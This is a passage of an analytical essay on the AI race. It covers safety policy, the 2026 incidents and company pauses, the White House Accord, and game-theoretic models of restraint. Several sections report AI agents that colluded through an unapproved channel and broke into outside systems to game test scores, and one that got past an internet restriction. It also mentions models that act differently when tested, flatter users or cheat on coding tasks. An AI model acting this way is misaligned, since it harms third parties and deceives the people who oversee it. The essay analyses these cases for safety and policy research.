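In the same revision, OpenAI removed persuasion, such as political manipulation, from the risks the framework covers. It explained this change differently, saying that persuasion didn't meet its definition of severe harm and that it would handle the problem through its rules on how people may use its products. Going by those reasons, the removal isn't evidence about the race.

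### China as an argument against regulation

Governments can also weaken safety to stay ahead. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Donald Trump revoked an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Three days later he signed another that made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". His administration gave competition as a reason for removing the safeguard, but his party had already promised to repeal the old order, partly because it considered the order left-wing. He might have revoked it even if China had no AI industry.

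The language has stayed much the same since. Rendall and colleagues quote the administration's promise to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning. In August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote of the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". The same day, Meta released an open-weight model, which anyone, including developers in China, can download. In September, when the head of Anthropic called for slower progress, Trump answered that AI needed only a smart president to keep it in check. He added, "We are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so."

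It is hard to know how many rules this argument has prevented. Opponents of California's 2024 safety-testing bill invoked China, but when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, his main stated objection was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, regardless of how they were used. A year later he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires frontier developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The China argument may explain why these laws mostly require disclosure, but legislators had other reasons to start with modest rules, including heavy lobbying and doubts about how to test AI.

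The argument would be stronger with numbers. Suppose a law delayed every American release by two weeks for testing. If companies could train their next models during the tests, the American lead would shrink by only two weeks in total, however many models followed, and most of a lead of four to eight months would remain. If the law also stopped training during each test, a company with four major models a year would lose eight weeks every year, and the lead could disappear within a few years. The effect on the lead depends heavily on the kind of rule, but people who invoke China often treat all rules alike.

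The industry is also divided on this. Reuters reported that on 9 September 2026 OpenAI, which had relied heavily on the China argument the year before, called for mandatory national safety rules.

### Agents that broke into other people's systems

Companies' conduct now offers some direct evidence about one part of the fourth premise, loss of control. In 2026, AI agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic got into outside computer systems without permission, which neither company had intended.

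The largest incident was the attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, during a test of OpenAI's agents. According to METR, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found out on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible.

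Ten days later Anthropic disclosed that two of its Claude models and an internal one had breached three real organisations, as the Anadolu Agency reported. The breaches happened during misconfigured security tests going back to April. In September the company disclosed a fourth incident, and OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites. On 20 September another OpenAI agent got past a restriction on internet access during training and asked an outside chatbot questions.

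The companies and METR give technical causes. Tests that should have been sealed off were not, and the agents pursued a good score in ways that nobody had authorised. People make mistakes like these when they hurry, but also when they work with something new. It would be much better evidence of haste if a company had overruled an internal warning to meet a deadline, or cut short a security review because a rival was about to release a model.

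In February 2026, safety experts claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the protections against misalignment that its own framework required for a model with such strong cyber skills. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and that this model had not been shown to do so. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the agents in the Hugging Face attack reportedly worked on their own for days, which seems to meet that condition. But even if the experts are right that OpenAI skipped a required safeguard, the company gave its reading of the rules as the reason, not pressure from a competitor.

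OpenAI was also late in updating its safety rules. When it revised its framework in April 2025, it said it expected to update it again before any of its models reached "Critical" capability, the highest level of danger. On 7 August 2026, it said it couldn't rule out that a model called Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity. Eleven days later, it was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). One would expect capability to catch up with the rules in a race, as it did here, but this could also happen to a single developer whose research went faster than planned.

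A comparison with a slower developer would help to show whether competition caused these accidents, but every company with agents this capable is in the race. Similar accidents happened at OpenAI and at Anthropic, which presents itself as the more cautious of the two, and this suggests a common cause. One possible cause is competitive pressure. Another is that current methods can't reliably contain such agents, however slowly companies develop them. In that case, racing matters because it leaves less time to find better methods.

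### What the companies held back

The same companies have also delayed their own work, which a simple model of the race would not predict. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. The company also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. On 1 September it classified Astra as Critical in cybersecurity, and two days later it began releasing Astra, at first to a limited set of organisations. The version for the general public refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks.

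A broader pause followed in September. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped the training run involved in the 20 September incident. The company then said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead tied the decision to the earlier probing of government websites. OpenAI promised to resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. On 28 September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

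On 31 August, Anthropic announced that it had halted cyber tests with outside parties and, for several weeks, paused its riskier training environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. Its revised policy did not require either step, and the company had no commanding lead at the time. In April it had clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit, and critics who took the February change to mean that it never would were wrong in this case. The pause was narrow, though, and Anthropic released a new model, Claude Fable 5.1, the day after the announcement.

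In September Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. He mentioned the delay while suggesting that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down, since companies could make such decisions themselves. This explanation comes from Meta, and outsiders can't easily check whether the model was otherwise ready.

These decisions are evidence against the claim that competition always overrides safety. Shelving a finished model a few weeks before its release is expensive, and OpenAI did it with several rivals close behind. But almost all the pauses came after something had gone wrong. A company whose agents have just attacked another business has reasons to stop that have little to do with superintelligence. It may fear lawsuits, lose customers or face a Senate investigation, as OpenAI did in September. Even if racing weakens safety, companies may still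 pause, but less than they would without rivals. Nobody knows whether OpenAI would have waited two weeks or six months in August if it had been the only company capable of building Astra.

Holding back a release also slows a race less than holding back training, because the company's researchers can use the unreleased model to help build the next one while customers wait. OpenAI's September pause was unusual in covering training and much of the use of its strongest models, so it was a more serious sacrifice than a delayed launch.

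### Did rivals gain?

Companies would have good reason not to repeat a short pause if it let competitors overtake them, but the August pause seems to have set OpenAI back little. On 7 September, a few days after its release, Astra tied for first place with Claude Fable 5.1 on an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, with 53 points each.

By the end of the month Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led the same index with 58. Anthropic launched the model on 22 September, two days after the incident that led to OpenAI's broader pause, so it must have finished most of the work before then. Google must also have done most of the work on Gemini 4 Argon, the frontier model it announced on 30 September, before the incident. Anthropic's lead is therefore little evidence that it gained by continuing while OpenAI paused. A pause in training affects the rankings only when the next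 model is late, so any ground OpenAI lost through the September pause would show months afterwards.

Investors didn't immediately punish OpenAI. Reuters reported on 29 September, citing Bloomberg, that the company was seeking to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. Investors may care more about which company leads in five years than about a lost month, or they may expect a company that can contain its agents to win more customers.

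Two weeks is also only 6% to 12% of the American lead over China, which is four to eight months. The lead of one American company over another can be a few weeks or nothing, so the race at home is a stronger obstacle to pausing than the race with China, although politicians talk mostly about China. If one company alone stops for months, its domestic rivals are the most likely to take its place.

### The White House Accord

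On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan describes four layers of oversight that each company agrees to put in place:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they are aligned, including in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work.
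3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the results.

The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards.

The accord goes further on outside audits than the companies' own policies did. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy requires outside review of its risk reports only in special cases, such as when the company has heavily redacted a report on a "highly capable" model. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI promises independent tests if it thinks a release warrants them and if they are "available and feasible". Under the accord, every signatory should have an auditor as a matter of course. That could also ease the problem Anthropic described in February, because a company loses less by paying for careful checks if its main American rivals pay for them too.

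But the accord sets no penalty for companies that don't comply, and no Chinese developer signed it. The signatories say they are "committed to doing this", and the text leaves open whether to turn the steps into law later. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, which noted that nobody can enforce it in court. The companies don't have to publish their auditors' findings, so a customer or a rival may not learn that a company failed its audit.

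Gan's main criticism is that the accord sets no limit on speed. If audits made safety work more productive, the companies in his model would race harder and undo between 26% and 34% of the reduction in risk. A common limit on research would reduce risk far more. In his illustrative example, with a quarter of all computing power spent on safety, it would lower the chance of catastrophe to 4%, compared with 54% in a race. But his model can't measure how well audits work, so it may miss their main benefit, which is that an auditor who finds badly isolated agents before a test could prevent another incident like Hugging Face.

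Antitrust law would make it harder for companies to agree to limit the speed of their research. Gan cites a law firm's warning that the accord's regular meetings between competitors to set standards may draw antitrust scrutiny, even though they concern safety controls. An agreement among companies to slow down would carry a much greater legal risk, unless a government ordered or permitted it.

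## Whether the race is the most dangerous period

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 gave its staff more time to make its models safe. If every developer paused together, they would all gain time, but the race would also last longer. Whether the extra time would be worth the longer race depends partly on the argument's fifth premise, that the danger is greater during the race than before or after it.

### Where the race begins and ends

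The race phase begins when leading actors think superintelligence is within reach, and they have reached that view at different times. OpenAI's founders were worried in 2015 about who would develop AGI. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress called for a government programme to acquire it, and in October 2026 the White House set up its Super Intelligence Force. China's public plans still hardly mention AGI. American companies may therefore have been racing for years, while a race between the American and Chinese governments has barely begun.

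The end of this phase is just as hard to date. It comes when one actor wins, the rivals agree to stop, people lose control, or the technology becomes common. But if Fearon is right that a nuclear-armed country could still resist a superintelligent opponent, building superintelligence first might not be enough to win. The rivals would keep going, perhaps more desperately than before, and the phase could last until several of them had caught up.

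A disaster can also happen years after the mistake that caused it. One sensible rule is to count it in the period when people last had a realistic chance to prevent it. Rendall and colleagues think people could stop a misaligned superintelligence only before it became superintelligent, because afterwards it could copy itself across the internet or persuade people to leave it running. The rule would therefore count such a disaster as part of the race, even if nobody noticed it until later. But this way of counting favours the premise that the race is the most dangerous period, and someone who counts disasters by when people suffer from them may find the aftermath more dangerous.

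### Two meanings of "most dangerous"

The most dangerous period could be the one with the highest risk per year or the one that adds most to the total risk. If the risk is r in each year and the period lasts n years, the chance of a disaster during it is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ.

Suppose, for illustration, that the race carries a 5% risk of disaster each year and lasts five years. The total risk is then about 23%. If the risk afterwards is only 0.5% a year but continues for 50 years, the total for that later period is about 22%. The race is ten times as dangerous per year, but people entering either period face about the same total risk.

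However, people enter the aftermath only if they survive the race, which in this example happens 77% of the time. At the start of the race, the chance of a disaster during the 50 years after it is therefore 17%. The aftermath would have to last about 69 years to add as much to the total risk as the race does.

A government deciding where to put its best people this decade should care most about the risk per year, while someone who wants to know whether humanity will be mostly safe after the race should care about the total risk. The premise that the race is the most dangerous period is much easier to defend if danger means risk per year, because nobody knows how long the aftermath will last.

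### State risks and step risks

Whether a longer race is worse depends on the kind of danger. According to the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, Bostrom seems to have introduced the distinction between state risks and step risks in *Superintelligence*. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition, so it grows the longer that condition lasts. For example, if nobody learns to deflect asteroids, one is more likely to hit the Earth in the next 1,000 years than in the next ten. A step risk comes from changing to a new condition, and generally doesn't depend on how long the change takes.

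*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building superintelligence to a heart operation. The disease might kill the patient on any day, which is a state risk. The operation is a step risk, because the patient faces it once. Waiting makes sense if a better surgeon is on the way, but not if the patient will probably die first.

The dangers of the race, sorted this way, look roughly like this:

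| Danger | Mostly | Effect of a faster race |
|---|---|---|
| War between rivals | State risk | Less time for a crisis, unless haste makes crises more frequent |
| Loss of control | Step risk | Less time to prepare |
| Being overtaken | Step risk | One side's chances improve at the other's expense |
| Misuse | State risk | Dangerous AI spreads sooner, and the risk continues after the race |
| Tyranny by the winner | Step risk | Less time to agree on limits to the winner's power |

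A faster race may therefore reduce the risk of war but increase the risk of losing control. Suppose the risk of war is 2% a year. An eight-year race then has a 15% chance of war. If eight years of safety work reduce the chance of losing control at the end to 10%, the chance of at least one of the two disasters is 23%. A four-year race has an 8% chance of war. If the shorter preparation leaves a 20% chance of losing control, the combined chance is 26%, so the slower race is safer. If it leaves a 15% chance, the combined chance is 22% and the faster race is safer.

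This assumes that the yearly risk of war stays the same. If racing twice as fast also doubled that risk, the four-year race would have the same 15% chance of war as the eight-year one, but a higher chance of loss of control.

Bostrom summarises a 2021 model by Binder, in which people should keep working on safety before launch as long as the chance of a safe launch grows proportionally faster than the background risk accumulates. If another year would raise that chance from 80% to 84%, and the chance of war in that year is 2%, waiting raises the overall chance of success from 80% to about 82%. If another year with the same risk of war would only raise the chance of a safe launch from 90% to 91%, waiting lowers the overall chance of success from 90% to about 89%.

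Bostrom's own paper reaches a much more impatient conclusion, because it counts the interests of people now alive and treats ordinary deaths as a cost of waiting. In its simplest comparison, people can expect another 40 years of life without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it. If launching it immediately has a chance x of killing everyone, it raises their life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

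which is true for any x below about 97%. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the paper's support for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom notes in a version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* posted online that he set aside the question of how to minimise existential risk. The paper is therefore not an argument that rushing makes catastrophe less likely.

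Bostrom earlier saw less reason to hurry. According to *Superintelligence 27*, another thread from the reading group on his book, he thought the state risks of the world before advanced AI were low compared with the step risk of AI.

Under many assumptions, Bostrom's 2026 paper recommends moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. This would shorten the risky wait for AGI while leaving some time to prepare for full deployment. But pausing would be hard in a race, because a developer that close to deployment, with rivals a few months behind, would have its strongest reason to keep going.

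### Could faster progress be safer?

In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and Aschenbrenner, who urged the United States to compete fiercely, make a more general case for speed. They start from the idea that humanity is living through a "time of perils" that will end in either lasting security or destruction. This is a broader version of the fifth premise, since it covers nuclear weapons and biotechnology as well as AI.

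Some argue that stopping progress isn't safe if a dangerous technology already exists. Faster progress may bring protective technologies sooner, and richer societies are willing to spend more on safety. Goff (2025) explains that the total risk is the sum of the risks at every moment, so passing quickly through a dangerous stage can reduce the total even if it increases the danger in the short run.

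The argument is weaker for risks that come from developing a technology. According to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), the total risk doesn't change if progress only brings dangerous experiments forward. If a laboratory runs its experiments twice as fast and this doubles the yearly danger, the total stays the same because the laboratory finishes in half the time. But if the yearly danger quadruples, perhaps because staff check each experiment less carefully, the total roughly doubles. The argument about the race is that this second outcome will happen.

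The 2024 version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper also limited its claim to "sector-neutral" acceleration, in which all fields of technology speed up equally. A race to superintelligence would speed up AI capabilities most, and might take people and computing power away from safety research. The paper gives good reason to doubt that the slowest path is always the safest, but little support for racing.

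### The case for the race phase

During the race, developers would be building the most capable AI yet while still working out how to control it. Until recently, they could reassure themselves that their systems were too weak to do much harm. In *Unbridled AI Competition Invites Disaster*, a chapter of the Perry World House collection, Miles Brundage expects this reassurance to disappear soon. Safety will then depend on methods that are still immature. Rendall and colleagues point out that frontier systems can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently as a result. This makes a good test result weaker evidence that a system is safe.

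The rivals are also closely matched and unsure of each other's strength, which tempts them to cut back on safety and makes a war through miscalculation more likely. The nuclear powers took decades to develop rules for managing a crisis, and Rendall and colleagues think comparable rules for AI are still lacking.

Brundage worries in particular about a "flash war", in which two automated military systems respond to each other's moves so quickly that they cause great harm before any leader understands what is happening. He compares it to the stock market crash of 2010, when automated trading drove prices down within minutes. In 2025, he found no public evidence that governments had done much to prepare for such a war.

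Even without automated weapons, leaders might have too little time to think. MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) imagines the events of the past century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days, and Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to respond to an ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been "filled with far more risks". MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI advisers could help, but they expect human brains and institutional schedules to keep slowing decisions.

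People can learn from most disasters, but losing control of a superintelligence might leave nobody able to do so. Rendall and colleagues describe how a superintelligence could send its code to foreign governments and promise to help them dominate the world, so that shutting it down in one country would not be enough. They also suggest that people and an AI might each want to strike first, for fear of what the other would do. Having no second chance makes a given probability of disaster much more serious, though it doesn't make the disaster more likely.

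These conditions wouldn't necessarily disappear when the race ended. The winner would probably build more systems and might lose control of a later one. Rendall and colleagues also think decades without nuclear war have made people complacent, and they warn that early success with superintelligence could do the same. But a winner with no close rivals could take as long as it liked over each new system, which is probably the best reason to expect the risk per year to fall after a victory. If the race ended because many countries had superintelligence, none of them could take its time as safely.

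### The Cold War before and after 1962

The early Cold War is the main historical evidence that rivalry is most dangerous before the two sides understand each other. In *Racing Toward Clarity*, another chapter of the Perry World House collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that deep uncertainty between 1945 and 1962 led to repeated crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. During the Cuban crisis, the Soviet naval officer Vasily Arkhipov helped persuade a submarine captain not to fire a nuclear torpedo.

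The superpowers then began to make rules. They set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow in 1963, and in 1972 they limited some of their missiles and agreed on how their warships should behave near each other. They never again came as close to a direct war over territory as they had over Cuba.

The later Cold War had near misses too, but several of them began with a technical error. In November 1979, a training program made American computers show a huge Soviet missile attack. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, apparently because its satellites had registered reflected sunlight as launches. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided it was a false alarm. Two months later, a NATO exercise worried Soviet leaders, though historians disagree about how much.

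A war in 1983 would have been worse than one in 1962, because the Soviet Union had only a few dozen missiles that could reach the United States from its own territory in 1962 and well over a thousand in 1983. The chance of war per year may have been higher in the early period, but the later period lasted longer and threatened more deaths.

This is weak evidence for a general rule, and the absence of nuclear war adds almost nothing to it. Suppose the true risk was 2% a year for the 17 years up to 1962 and 0.5% a year for the next 28. The chance of avoiding nuclear war throughout both periods would have been 62%. If the two risks were swapped, making the later period more dangerous, the chance would still have been 52%. The case therefore depends on near misses, and the number people find depends on which archives are open and what they count as a near miss.

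The comparison with AI is also awkward because the race for the atomic bomb ended in 1945, when the Americans won. The crises came afterwards, the worst of them 13 years after the first Soviet test. They are perhaps better evidence of what happens when somebody wins a race without gaining dominance. They support the fifth premise only if the race to superintelligence continues through the uneasy period after the first country builds it, as it would if that country could not dominate the others.

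### The uncertain years before AGI

Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, which in 2025 she expected to last another 15 to 30 years. States would know that something powerful was coming, but could easily misjudge their rivals' progress and intentions. If developers moved faster, and openly enough for governments to follow their work, there would be less time for such mistakes.

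She expects AGI itself to make crises easier to manage. A government could use it to simulate the effects of a blockade or sanctions and predict how a rival would interpret them. If each side's system gave roughly the same forecasts, their leaders would be less likely to misunderstand each other. She doesn't think this would require a single AGI run by the United Nations, because governments and companies could keep their own systems and agree on how to test them.

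Much of the period Kreps fears falls within the race phase, since some leading actors already think superintelligence is near. Her main disagreement with the argument is therefore about whether moving faster reduces the danger. She treats uncertainty as a state risk, meaning one that accumulates the longer it lasts, so her case for speed is strongest if AGI is far away. If the risk of war is 1% a year, the chance of war is 26% over 30 years and 14% over 15. But Brundage predicted in the same collection that by the end of 2027, computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is roughly right, hurrying can remove only a year or two of uncertainty, and it might greatly increase the chance of losing control.

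Kreps also assumes that governments and rival companies will be able to see test results and estimate how much computing power each developer uses. She recognises that this is difficult, because a state that is open may be at a disadvantage if its rival isn't, and China might see secrecy as a way to keep an early lead. A race encourages developers to move quickly, as she wants, but also to keep secrets. Her chapter is mainly about war, and the technical failures it considers are misleading outputs, not loss of control.

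Brundage's evidence that speed leads to carelessness comes mostly from companies. He says outside testers now get a few days or weeks with a new model, while two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for many months. He accepts that better testing methods explain part of the change, but he thinks companies would fix more known problems before release if they explained all of it. In 2025 OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users too much, and popular coding tools still cheated on some tasks. These are signs of haste, but a chatbot that flatters users is a far less serious problem than an international crisis.

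### After someone wins

The aftermath could be worse than the race if the winner established a tyranny that nobody could remove. *AI acceleration* describes what the philosopher Toby Ord calls a "world in chains", in which a global regime uses surveillance and indoctrination to make resistance impossible. This would be an extreme case of lock-in, where an arrangement becomes practically impossible to change. Dictatorships have ended because the dictator died, the army changed sides or the country lost a war. A ruler with superintelligence might use machines instead of soldiers and have no foreign enemy strong enough to threaten the regime. The ruler might also live longer, or leave an AI to enforce their wishes after death.

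Risk per year is a poor measure of the danger of tyranny, because the decisive event might take a few weeks but people would live with the result for centuries. Someone who compares the race with its aftermath by how much people suffer in each could reasonably consider the aftermath far worse, even if the chance of tyranny were small.

But the last good chance to prevent a tyranny probably comes before the race ends. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that agreements to share power after AGI are feasible only if people work on them before the intelligence explosion. They also want data centres and chip production spread among democratic countries, so that no single group controls them all. If a disaster should be counted in the period that held the last good chance to prevent it, much of the risk of tyranny belongs to the race.

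A careful and restrained winner might also make the aftermath unusually safe, because it could stop others from building dangerous AI and take decades over its own next step. The period after a victory could therefore be the safest in modern history or the worst.

### When many people have it

Fearon fears a different danger after the race. He thinks AGI's worst effect on national security would be to help individuals and small groups make biological or chemical weapons, or spread propaganda that destroys trust in government. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that AI could give terrorists the skills of expert hackers and virologists. Such people wouldn't need the world's best model, and Brundage expects them to get one that is good enough before effective global safeguards are in place.

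Even a tiny risk from each group adds up. If 1,000 groups had suitable AI, and each had a one-in-100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, the total risk would be about 1% a year. Over 50 years it would be 39%, compared with 23% for the five-year race in the earlier example. But better vaccines, safer software and tighter control of laboratory materials could reduce the risk over time. Brundage wants standards for releasing AI models that would delay the spread of the most dangerous abilities while societies build these defences. A race would leave less time to build them if it brought powerful models sooner or left them easier to steal.

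After the race, permanent tyranny and the spread of dangerous AI are unlikely to both be at their worst. A winner powerful enough to rule everyone could probably stop small groups from building dangerous AI, and if many groups had equally powerful AI, none could easily rule the rest. Adding the worst estimates for the two dangers would therefore overstate the total danger after the race.

### What experts have estimated

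Most published estimates cover a long period and don't show when the danger would be greatest. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) reports a survey in which experts gave an average 18% chance that high-level machine intelligence, roughly AI that can do most jobs as well as people, would cause an existential catastrophe. In another, the median expert gave a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at about 10%.

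These figures predate the current race, and none of them separates the race from what follows. According to Rendall and colleagues, 40% of the researchers in a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. That provides a date, but a system may seek power without getting it, and the race could end before or after 2043.

Neither the estimates for the race alone nor the survey totals can establish whether the race is the most dangerous period. The estimates for the race, such as Delaney's for a Chinese attack and Gan's for a catastrophe, are mostly one person's guesses or worked examples. The survey totals don't show when the risk occurs. A total risk of 18% could mean almost 4% a year during a five-year race and no danger afterwards, or a steady 0.2% a year for a century.

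## Whether rivals can hold back

Even an extremely dangerous race can be impossible to avoid if each rival does better by racing, no matter what the others do. Many people who favour racing think AI rivals are in this position. The essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes this view, which it summarises as wanting to stop but believing that somebody worse, especially China, would then build the technology.

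At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, someone asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. According to *Racing to Ruin*, he answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. If both meant what they said, they keep racing because they doubt their rivals would stop.

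### Two kinds of dilemma

Suppose two states can each race or hold back. Winning the race, and so dominating the other, is worth 10. Being dominated is worth 0, and the present balance, without superintelligence, is worth 6 to each. If either races, there is a 20% chance of a disaster that hits both. If both race and avoid disaster, each is equally likely to win. These numbers are illustrative.

If a disaster is no worse than being dominated, it is also worth 0, and one state's payoffs look like this:

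| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 6 | 0 |
| Race | 8 | 4 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state gets a higher payoff by racing whatever its rival does, so it would race even if it were certain that the rival would hold back. Both therefore race and get a payoff of 4, although each would get 6 if both held back.

Now suppose a disaster might kill everyone, and each state values it at −20. A disaster is 20% likely whenever anyone races, so every payoff except the one for mutual restraint falls by 4:

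| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 6 | −4 |
| Race | 4 | 0 |

This is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. On these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance of its rival holding back is above two-thirds.

The game changes once a disaster is worth less than −10, because going from defeat to disaster is then a bigger loss than going from victory to defeat. But however bad the disaster, a state would still do worse by holding back alone, because its restraint wouldn't make disaster any less likely while its rival raced. If disaster were worth −100, for example, racing against a racing rival would give −16 and holding back would give −20. But if a second racer raised the chance of disaster from 20% to 30%, a state would do better to hold back alone once a disaster was worth less than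 −35. The case for holding back alone therefore depends on whether one side's restraint makes disaster less likely when the other side keeps racing, and researchers have built opposite answers into their models.

### Reasons for racing as reasons against it

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual case for racing is self-defeating. That case assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act to protect their own survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and ask what else follows from them.

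Racing creates a serious risk of war. If an American superintelligence could overcome China's nuclear deterrent, China would have a strong reason to attack the project before it was finished. America could avoid this danger only if China didn't understand the stakes, didn't know about the project or expected to win the race. But people who argue for racing assume that China understands the stakes. A project that needs enormous data centres would be hard to hide, and if China had a good chance of winning, America couldn't count on winning.

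Loss of control also becomes more likely, because the advantage would be decisive only after a very fast jump in capability, and methods for controlling AI are least likely to keep up with such a jump.

Winning might also destroy the institutions the winner wanted to protect, because the few people in charge of a system that could defeat foreign armies could use it against courts and elections at home. Racing would make this danger worse, since developers would work quickly and in secret, leaving the public and Congress little time to set limits.

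For these reasons Katzke and Futerman describe the race as a trust dilemma. In their example, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, racing together 1 and holding back alone 0. A state should then hold back if there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. This threshold is far lower than the two-thirds in the earlier example because racing alone is worth so little here. If Katzke and Futerman are right about the dangers, even rough checks on a rival might be enough to justify holding back.

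They concede that a state could still race to protect its own survival. Suppose Washington sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if Washington doesn't. If Washington considers Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control, it will go ahead. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view of the atomic bomb, saying it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

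The argument is strongest against people who expect superintelligence to bring total dominance. Someone who expects a large but limited advantage can hope for a smaller gain at a smaller risk, since rivals would have less reason to attack and developers might have more time to keep control. Katzke and Futerman reply that a country slightly behind could then keep up, so there would be less need to race. They assume that states mainly want security, but a leader who wanted to silence opponents at home might count the concentration of power as a benefit.

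*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), formally models a similar choice. Two countries choose at the same time between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The first to build AGI benefits more than the other, which adopts the technology later. If the first mover's advantage exceeds the perceived downside of accelerating, both tend to accelerate. If the downside is greater, cooperation becomes stable, though the countries may still accelerate out of mistrust.

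In this model, the race always ends with exactly one country building AGI, so the model can show when rivals might slow down but not when they might stop. Both countries also have the same information and the same beliefs about the risks, which isn't true of the United States and China. Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), finds that accumulating dangers could also create conditions for cooperation.

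### When a pause serves a state's own interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad a disaster must be before a selfish state would rather pause. Their model has two states, a front-runner and a laggard, and four variables:

- The capability gap, Δ, is how far the front-runner is ahead.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1, and a rival's safe win is worth 1 − W.
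- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, means that a disaster is worth −C to both states.
- The uncertainty, σ, determines how often the state that is behind wins anyway.

If both states do the same thing, the front-runner wins with probability

P = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/σ)).

A state that wins after pausing has no chance of causing a disaster, while one that wins by racing has a 15% chance, so its safety, s, is 0.85. But racing against a paused rival multiplies a state's odds of winning by exp(B), where B = (1 − s)/σ.

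Take two equally capable states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. If both pause, each wins half the time, which is worth 0.5. B is 1.5, so a state that races alone multiplies its odds by about 4.5 and wins 82% of the time. Its payoff is

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), or roughly 0.69 − 0.12C.

This is less than 0.5 when C is above about 1.6, so from there on a state will pause if its rival does. More generally, if P is a state's own chance of winning when both do the same, it will pause alongside a pausing rival when

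C ≥ W(1 − exp(−B))(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1,

and will pause even if the rival races when

C ≥ sW(exp(B) − 1)(1 − P)/(1 − s) − 1.

For two equal states, the second threshold is about 8.9. In the trust dilemma between 1.6 and 8.9, either mutual restraint or a mutual race is stable. These are the values of C that lead to each outcome, for W = 1 and σ = 0.1:

| Front-runner's chance if both do the same | Both race | Either is stable | Only the laggard races | Both pause |
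|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (Δ = 0) | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 73% (Δ = 0.1) | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 88% (Δ = 0.2) | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

A front-runner with a big lead will probably win without taking risks, so even a fairly low fear of disaster is enough to make it pause. The laggard will probably lose unless it gambles, so it has to fear disaster more before it pauses. If their fear falls between those two levels, the leader pauses and the laggard races past it if it can.

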